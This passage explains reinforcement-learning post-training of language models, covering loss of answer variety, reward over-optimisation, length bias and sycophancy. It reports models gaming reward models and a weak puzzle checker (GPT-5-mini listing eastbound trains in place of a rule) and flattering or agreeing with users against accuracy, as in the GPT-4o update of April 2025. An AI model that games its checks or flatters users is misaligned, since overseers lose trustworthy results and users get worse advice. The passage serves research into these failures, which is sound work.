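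As of 2026, many developers combine the methods or choose between them based on whether a program can check the answer. Olmo 3, an open model family, is trained with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then a form of GRPO with verifiable rewards and no KL penalty. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes using a GRPO variant without a reward model, because code could check the answer to every training prompt. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, notes that such projects often skip preference training. Lambert observes that many developers of reasoning models have switched off the KL penalty. Without this penalty (β = 0), the ideal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring answers, which is less of a worry when the score comes from a sound check than when it comes from a reward model.

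Developers still use learned judgements to score open-ended answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes GRPO with a generative reward model that compares each of the policy's answers with a fixed "anchor" answer. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead, the scores in each group covered only about a quarter of the available range. The developers also subtracted a length penalty because the judge preferred longer answers. An earlier version of the recipe collapsed when the policy learned to exploit its reward model. For the final version, the developers' automatic evaluation predicted a 56.5% win rate against a rival model, GLM 5.2, and human raters preferred Beam 56.3% of the time.

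### Answers the policy never tries

PPO and GRPO train the policy only on answers it writes itself. Suppose a reference model corrects the user about Sydney once in 10,000 answers and GRPO draws 16 answers per prompt. On average, a correction would appear once in 625 groups, however highly the reward model would score it. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group. *What Broke & Why* recommends supervised fine-tuning first, so that good attempts appear often enough for reinforcement learning to find them.

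The ideal solution depends on the starting point in the same way. At β = 0.1, the lead of 0.405 raises the probability of an agreeable answer from 30% to 96%, but from 1% to only 37%, and from 0.01% to about 0.6%. Shapira and colleagues conclude from this that optimisation has almost nothing to amplify when the reference model almost always gives the right answer, whatever the user believes.

Policy optimisation is therefore better at making a model reliable than at teaching it something new. In the experiments of Ivison and colleagues, no preference dataset changed the factual knowledge score by as much as one point. The pretrained Olmo 3 model, for example, could already solve nearly all of a set of school mathematics problems, but not dependably. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), it solved 56% of them in one attempt, while the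 fully trained reasoning version solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, every version solved 94% to 97% of the problems at least once.

Training can partly overcome this limit. Each update changes parameters that the model uses for many answers, so it can also make similar answers more likely, even if they were not sampled. An answer that starts out rare can also become common enough for later rounds to build on.

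### The loss of variety

A policy that puts most of its probability on the highest-scoring answers will repeat itself. That is desirable when users ask for the capital of Australia, provided the answer is correct, but it also means that different users who ask for a poem, a list of ideas or advice while grieving get much the same reply.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues measured how RLHF affects the variety of answers in 2023, using 7-billion-parameter Llama models. They drew 16 answers to each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, their meaning and how often they contradicted each other. Models trained with RLHF gave much less varied answers to the same prompt than models with supervised fine-tuning alone. On some measures, their answers to different prompts were also more alike, which suggests that they write in a similar style whatever the question. The RLHF models gave better answers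 on unfamiliar material, such as news articles after training on Reddit posts, as judged by GPT-4.

One explanation is that optimisation magnifies small differences in score. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) add another, typicality bias, which is people's tendency to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers from an earlier HelpSteer dataset in which raters had judged both answers equally correct. The answer to which a pretrained model assigned a higher probability tended to get the higher helpfulness rating.

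Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its probability under the reference model. Putting this into the ideal solution gives

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality/β).

Optimisation then raises the old probabilities of equally good answers to a power greater than 1. Suppose the reference model produces one joke twice as often as another of the same quality. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the power is 2 and the first joke becomes four times as common as the second. With β = 0.02, the power is 6 and it becomes 64 times as common. Better raters would not necessarily help, because even a perfectly accurate reward model would learn the preference for typical text.

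These values of α are invented. Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimated α at 0.57 and 0.65 with two different pretrained models, but they used the average probability per token and a scale of helpfulness ratings, so their estimates can't be used directly in the formula. Some of the more typical answers may have received higher ratings because they were clearer than other equally correct answers.

Much of the variety survives inside the model. Zhang, Yu and colleagues found that asking chatbots for five responses with a probability for each, instead of a single response, increased the variety of poems, stories and jokes by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for one answer at a time produces much less variety. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when models had to pick evenly among several options, more than 94% of calls returned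 the same one. In some cases the favoured option was over a million times as likely as the alternative, a gap too large for the randomness settings in commercial services to overcome.

Preference training is only one source of the problem. Karouzos and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models through every stage of training and measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. The Think version writes out its reasoning before it answers, the Instruct version answers directly, and RL-Zero goes straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The changes are given as percentages of the pretrained model's variety.

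| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss occurred while it was imitating example answers, which came from only two other models. Instruct learned from a wider range of sources. It had more left to lose when DPO began, and it lost much more than Think at that stage. The two rows are not independent, though, because Instruct's fine-tuning started from the already narrowed Think model. DPO is the only stage here that tests preference training, because the reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards.

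Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To exclude these, Karouzos and colleagues measured variety among correct answers only. On a test of following precise instructions, 83% of the loss remained, so the model had mostly narrowed its range of good answers. On a set of programming problems, only 38% remained. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a finding that, after preference training, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness each got answers that all meant the same thing. Consistent answers to factual questions are not a loss if they are correct, so this figure may also overstate how much useful variety was lost.

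The trade-off between variety and quality is clearest in fiction. The trained Think and Instruct models lost about 63% of their variety in story writing, yet an AI judge preferred their stories to the pretrained model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept nearly all of its variety but won only about half of its comparisons. The trained models are better for someone who reads a single story, though a teacher who receives thirty will notice the repetition.

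Collapse is also not inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models, on some datasets, give answers that are more varied than the human answers they are meant to match.

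## Over-optimisation: when a higher score stops meaning a better answer

Policy optimisation raises the reward model's score, but the answers improve only while the score tracks their quality. Past some point, the answers stop improving or get worse even though the score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimisation and often cite Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

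### Why the highest scores are the least reliable

Suppose that an answer's score is its true quality plus a random error. The highest-scoring answers are then partly the best ones and partly the ones with the luckiest errors. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case where quality and error are independent and both follow a normal distribution. If V is the variance of the quality and W the variance of the error, then on average

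quality above average = score above average × V / (V + W).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 2 points above average is only 1 point better than average.

Errors of this kind waste some of the optimisation, but they don't make answers worse, because a higher score still means a better answer on average. Quality falls only if the errors change as the policy changes. A reward model learns from answers that earlier models wrote. If the longer answers in that data were usually better, it can learn that longer is always better. Optimisation then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any the raters saw, because they score well, and the data has no labels for such answers to correct the error.

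Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human raters in 2020. Light optimisation improved their model's summaries, but under much stronger optimisation the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring the whole rise and fall with human raters would require very many labels. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI replaced the raters with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter model from InstructGPT, and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score as optimisation increased.

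Let D be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold score, measured from that policy's average, followed two curves:

best-of-N: gold score = D × (a − b × D)

reinforcement learning: gold score = D × (a − b × ln D)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods. A larger a means faster improvement at the start, and a larger b means the improvement stops sooner.

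For best-of-N, the KL divergence is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 6 for N = 1,000 and 10 for N = 60,000. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gold score is 0.90 at N = 16 and peaks at 1.00 near N = 150. It then falls to 0.95 at N = 1,000 and 0.66 at N = 60,000, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions were correct up to N = 60,000.

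Larger proxies had a smaller b and reached higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Policy size mattered less. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The curves describe averages over many questions, and single questions are less orderly. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-N with a small proxy chose these answers:

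| N | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A description of a tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A borehole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The gold model scored the pothole above the sponge, which few people would do. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from the gold model, so it does not measure the gold model's mistakes or account for answers that fool human raters.

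### What later work confirmed and revised

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but they had no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and trained proxies of up to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score achievable with a proxy rose in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This 500-fold increase in M raised √(ln M) only from 2.5 to 3.6.

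Their theory also implies that the KL divergence a developer can safely allow grows with ln M, so doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million. The exact formula is less certain than the diminishing returns, since plain ln M fitted some of the results about as well. The smallest dataset covered only two prompts and the largest 1,000, so some of the improvement may come from the wider range of prompts. The experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy.

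DPO over-optimises too, although it has no separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models to summarise Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, using seven values of β. GPT-4 judged the summaries against human-written ones. The win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fitted the results well. When β was small, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse.

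The smallest model, with a billion parameters, began to over-optimise almost immediately. This differs from the earlier finding that policy size mattered little, probably because a DPO policy is also its own reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model.

### Longer answers

Length is the standard example of over-optimisation, partly because it is easy to measure. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a collection of long answers to general questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To find out how much of the higher reward came from length, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards before and after training within each band. Only 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a set of synthetic dialogues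 and 53% on technical questions, where answers had been close to the length limit from the start.

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that scored answers only on how close they were to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy beat the supervised fine-tuned model 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On the dialogues, it won 64% of the time, compared with 63% for ordinary PPO.

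The judges were language models, which may favour long answers, but length alone doesn't explain these wins. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula wrote 118 tokens per answer, while picking the longest of eight answers from the fine-tuned model produced 141 tokens and won just 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty kept the policy from padding its answers with repetition, so it learned to be more descriptive instead. Whether or not they are right, a policy can win more comparisons after RLHF even if the reward contains no information about quality beyond length.

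Those reward models were weak by current standards. WebGPT's predicted only 61.5% of the labels in a held-out test. Developers have since curated their data to remove the preference for length, but Fein and colleagues still found significant effects of length in all five reward models they tested, including several that now penalise long answers.

### OpenAI's goblins

Developers now know to check for length and other surface features, such as lists and jargon, but nobody had thought to look for the habit that OpenAI traced in its April 2026 account.

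After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI started checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include both in the check. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and its use of "gremlin" by 52%, but the increases did not seem alarming at the time.

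The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation pointed to the "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for a playful mentor who undercuts pretension. Nerdy accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often as other responses.

The instructions explained only part of the difference. The reward for the personality also favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited. OpenAI did not publish the size of the advantage, but policy optimisation can turn even a small, consistent advantage into a habit.

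OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but the habit spread to answers generated without them. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which developers reuse the model's answers for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the rewarded words even more likely. When the company searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found that mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had also become verbal tics, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

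OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause. It never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool, to suppress these mentions.

The company did not report training a comparison model without the reused answers, so the feedback loop is a plausible explanation that it has not tested directly. If it is right, a KL penalty would do little to stop such a habit from passing between models, because the penalty measures distance from a reference model, and the next reference model would already have the habit.

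### How well the remedies work

**KL penalty and early stopping.** When Gao and colleagues added KL penalties of different strengths, the gold score still depended only on how far the policy had moved. A stronger penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, so ending training sooner would have worked as well. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports later simulations in which tuning the penalty's weight did raise the gold score, but by less than correcting the reward model as the policy changed.

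Early stopping requires the developer to recognise when answer quality peaks. The reward model's own score keeps rising past that point, so the developer needs new human judgements or some other independent test.

A KL penalty can also fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. Suppose the reference model gives a worthless answer once in a billion attempts, and the reward model mistakenly scores it at 10,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time gains about 100 points of average reward, while its KL divergence is only 0.15. The other 99% of its answers are no better than before. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that such policies exist when the errors are "heavy-tailed", meaning that extreme errors are not rare enough. The reward models they examined appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which the penalty can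 work, but they caution that future rewards may differ.

Collecting new comparisons of the current policy's answers addresses the cause more directly, because it trains the reward model on the kind of answers it now has to score. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four rounds of this with small models and a gold reward model. Strong optimisation eventually pushed the gold score below zero in the first round, but the score stayed positive in later rounds. Training each reward model on the labels from all rounds so far worked best. Gains levelled off after three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

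Gao and colleagues had predicted these diminishing returns. Under simplifying assumptions, their formula implies that splitting a training run into k rounds adds b × D × ln k to the final gold score. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b × D, and from three to four only 0.29 × b × D.

Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by starting each training round from the supervised fine-tuned model. Policies that continued from an over-optimised predecessor often failed to recover, even with a better reward model.

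**Ensembles.** A developer can train several reward models and combine their scores, for example by using the lowest, so that an answer has to satisfy all of them. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tested this approach. According to the evidence review in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), cautious ways of combining scores can substantially reduce over-optimisation, particularly when the labels contain errors.

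An ensemble of reward models fails when all its members make the same mistake. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles worked better if their members came from separate pretraining runs than if they differed only in fine-tuning. Even in the more varied ensembles, the members shared some errors, which the policy learned to exploit. Training all the members on the same skewed preference pairs could produce such errors.

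Singhal and colleagues tried several ways to limit length, and none worked on all three datasets. Tripling the weight of the KL penalty cut WebGPT answers from 230 tokens to 120, but the resulting policy won only 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Balancing the training pairs by length removed most of the WebGPT reward model's preference for long answers, but the model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance.

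More recent corrections can also replace one problem with another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for each token from the reward. With the strongest penalty, answers shrank from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Runs without the length penalty had no such effect. Reward models tend to give hedged answers lower scores, and hedges are easy to cut when every token is penalised.

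An ordinary test of the reward model can miss this. Lamparth and colleagues re-examined a published correction that reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of prompts. Best-of-N, however, compares answers to the same prompt. When answers were compared that way, all four leading reward models scored shorter answers higher after the correction, and for three of them the link with length was stronger than before. The researchers also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such preferences, and none reported enough about the trained policies to show that a correction had removed one bias without creating another.

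### Automatic checks can fail too

Verifiable rewards avoid a learned reward model's errors, but a policy can still exploit a check that tests too little. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, gave models puzzles about trains and asked for a general rule for which ones go east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested the rule only on the trains in the puzzle, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed.

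GPT-5-mini used such shortcuts 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which did not have this kind of training, never used them. Because these models differ in many other ways, the researchers also trained two identical models with different checkers. With the weak checker, shortcuts became more common as training went on. The other checker renamed the trains before testing the rule, so a list of names would fail but a real rule would still pass. The model trained with it learned almost no shortcuts.

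## Sycophancy: from raters' choices to models that agree too much

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Researchers have measured it in preference data, reward models and trained policies, and have measured its effects on users, so its path through training is better documented than that of any other side effect. The evidence only partly supports the usual explanation, which is that raters like answers that agree with the user and the model learns to provide them.

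Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument or a poem when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When a user challenged an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. The assistants could identify who wrote 15 famous poems, but when a user credited one to the wrong poet, they often analysed it without correcting the error.

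### A mild preference in the data

To see whether raters had encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness half of Anthropic's data. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful or empathetic they were and whether they matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted the formula

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α₁φ₁ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))),

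where φ is 1 if answer A shows more of a feature, −1 if answer B does and 0 if they are equal, and α is the weight that raters seem to give the feature. The formula predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to, about as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the top one. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win. No single feature changed the probability by more than about 6 percentage points, so the preference for agreement was mild. Policy optimisation can still amplify it greatly. If agreeing answers win 56% of the time, their score lead is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. At β = 0.1, that lead would take a policy from agreeing in 30% of its answers to 83%, compared with 96% for the 60% majority in the Sydney example.

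However, agreement is often the right response, and a count of agreeable answers doesn't show whether the user needed correcting. The Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The first three columns of figures below cover all comparisons in which the user made a claim. The last column gives the difference for invalid claims about morals or relationships.

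| Dataset | Preferred answer agrees more | Preferred answer agrees less | Difference (points) | Difference for invalid moral claims (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic helpful and harmless | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the two answers being compared most often agreed with the user to the same degree. Chatbot Arena visitors' preference for agreement was strongest where agreement was least warranted. Anthropic's raters preferred agreement mainly where it was appropriate, and Community Alignment's raters slightly preferred answers that resisted a bad moral claim.

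One possible reason is that Arena visitors vote on answers to their own questions. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this makes preference data more sycophantic, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to confirm it.

If most users in a dataset are right, raters will correctly prefer answers that agree with them, and a reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train any models on the data.

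### When the wrong answer is convincing

Raters may also choose a sycophantic answer because they can't tell it is wrong. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They compared a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a sycophantic reply that defended the misconception. To make the sycophantic replies persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest.

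The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply higher than the bare correction 95% of the time. This is partly because the model rewards detail, and the bare correction gave no reasons. The explained correction is a fairer comparison, and it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply. On the hardest group of misconceptions, though, the sycophantic reply scored higher 45% of the time.

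Crowd workers showed a similar pattern. Five people judged each pair without internet access. They mostly chose the correction with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions became harder to recognise. These workers had not written the prompts and had no stake in the user's belief, so their errors came more from a lack of knowledge than from vanity. Collecting more labels from equally uninformed people would not remove those errors.

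### When optimisation increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues worked out the conditions under which policy optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. For a prompt x that contains a false belief, let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the belief and 0 if it corrects it. If π* is the ideal policy under the KL-penalised objective, then

share of agreeing answers under π* − share under π_ref = Cov(A, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

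where Cov is the covariance across the reference model's answers. Agreement increases exactly when this covariance is positive, which means that agreeing answers have a higher average value of exp(r/β) than corrections do. Writing p for the share of agreeing answers before optimisation, and m₁ and m₀ for the average of exp(r/β) among agreeing answers and corrections, the covariance equals

p × (1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀).

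Under light optimisation, a model comes to agree more often if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections, and less often if they score lower. Under strong optimisation, a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can reverse this result. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0.5 and the tenth, which is unusually persuasive, scores 2. Agreeing answers then average only 0.65. A policy that initially agrees 30% of the time will agree 26% of the time after optimisation at β = 1. At β = 0.1, where optimisation is stronger, it will agree 99.9% of the time, because it will almost always give one of the answers that score 2.

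The next step is to connect the scores to the raters. Only comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction can tell a reward model which kind to favour, and Shapira and colleagues call these mixed pairs. If P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in such a pair, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

B(x) = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs.

When the Bradley–Terry model describes the raters correctly and there is unlimited data, B(x) equals the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of corrections. If the model fits imperfectly, agreeing answers still score higher on average whenever B(x) is positive and large compared with the error.

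B(x) depends on how large the majorities are as well as how many there are. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time in nine of ten mixed pairs, but only 5% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. B(x) is then −0.11, so corrections score higher on average even though most raters prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten pairs.

The researchers tested how often public reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions and added either a user's mistaken suggestion or a user's challenge to a correct answer. For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to agree and 64 under instructions to correct the user. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The rate was slightly higher for challenges than for mistaken suggestions.

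They then applied best-of-N to answers written without such instructions. Sycophancy rose with N on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is partly expected, since a reward model that scores agreement higher will tend to select it. But the researchers had measured the scores on a different model's answers, so the preference at least carried over from one model's answers to another's. The policy was also more sycophantic after PPO training than before it.

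Optimisation should therefore make a model less sycophantic on most prompts. Sharma and colleagues' experiments also gave mixed results. Best-of-N sampling with Claude 2's reward model produced fewer answers that changed to suit the user's belief and fewer that repeated the user's mistakes about poems. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model repeated such mistakes and gave biased feedback more often.

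### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief:

corrected reward = r(x, y) − λ × A.

The smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing is λ = β × ln(m₁/m₀), or zero if that number is negative. In the Sydney example, λ is 0.405, which exactly cancels the lead that raters gave the agreeable answer. The policy would then agree 30% of the time, as it did before optimisation. Among all policies that don't increase agreement, this one is provably the closest to the policy that ordinary RLHF would produce.

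A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so they also describe a single λ for all prompts with false beliefs. Either version needs a program to recognise both false beliefs and answers that endorse them, but users often only imply their beliefs, and models can endorse a belief by omission. The policy could learn to exploit the program's mistakes, just as it exploits a reward model's.

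In a 2024 experiment cited by Shapira and colleagues, Papadatos and Freedman found that subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-N sampling. The main advantage claimed for the minimal penalty is that it preserves more of the other benefits of preference training than a cruder correction would, but nobody has tested this yet.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

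OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday the company had concluded that this behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

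In its longer account on 2 May, OpenAI explained how the update's new reward, based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, could encourage sycophancy. Such ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can also favour agreeable answers. The update also included changes to memory and to the freshness of the training data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

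The company did not attribute the sycophancy to thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone. It wrote that each of the changes "may have played a part", and that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It did not report retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested the reward's effect directly.

The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of judgement as the reward. OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. The company's automatic tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, and others were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between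 these impressions and the favourable results, and it released the model, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

### What agreement does to users

If users reward agreement, it matters whether agreement also benefits them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues examined how chatbots respond to people who describe their own conduct. They gave 11 models three sets of messages: 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts by people the community had judged to be in the wrong, and 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest actions.

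The article's headline result is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans", a figure in percentage points. According to the counts in the preprint that Cheng, Lee and colleagues posted in 2025, human replies to requests for advice affirmed the user 39% of the time, and the models did so 87% of the time on average. That is a gap of 48 points, but in relative terms the models affirmed users more than twice as often. The models also affirmed 51% of the Reddit authors and 47% of the harmful actions, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is about 49.

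These rates exclude replies that neither clearly affirmed nor clearly rejected the action, which made up 57% to 86% of the models' replies to requests for advice. When the researchers counted clear affirmations as a share of all replies, all but two models still exceeded the human rate. The human rate for the Reddit posts is zero because of how the researchers chose the posts.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. Participants rated, on scales from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

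| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying the tone of the reply | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated author | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The figures show how much higher or lower people rated themselves after supportive replies than after critical ones. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received supportive ones.

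People nevertheless rated the supportive replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the model more, and in the live experiment were 13% more inclined to return to it with similar questions. Training on such ratings would reward the replies that made people less willing to apologise. Telling participants that a reply came from an AI lowered their trust in it but did not reduce its influence on their judgement, so such a label would offer little protection.

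The experiments had no neutral condition. The critical chatbot was instructed to regard the user's actions as unjustified, so the results compare approval with disapproval and don't show how a balanced adviser would have affected people. The supportive chatbot was more realistic, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 endorsed users about as often as it did when given the same conversations. The researchers measured what people intended to do right after the chats, but not whether they later apologised.

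### Sycophancy before preference training

A model can be sycophantic before any rater has compared its answers. Sharma and colleagues observed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic at the start of reinforcement learning, and they concluded that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contribute to the behaviour.

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used three tests to track sycophancy in three open models through training. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user argues with it. The opinion test measures how often a model sides with the user's stated view, where 50% would be neutral. ELEPHANT counts advice replies that comfort the user, avoid direct guidance or accept a questionable premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers at each stage.

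| Test | Model | Pretrained | After fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
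| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. It lowered the score in four others, and the net change across all nine was an increase of 0.3 points. Fine-tuning had a much larger effect on advice, adding 27 to 35 points. The largest late increase, 11.7 points on the opinion test, came from Olmo 3's final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses no human preferences.

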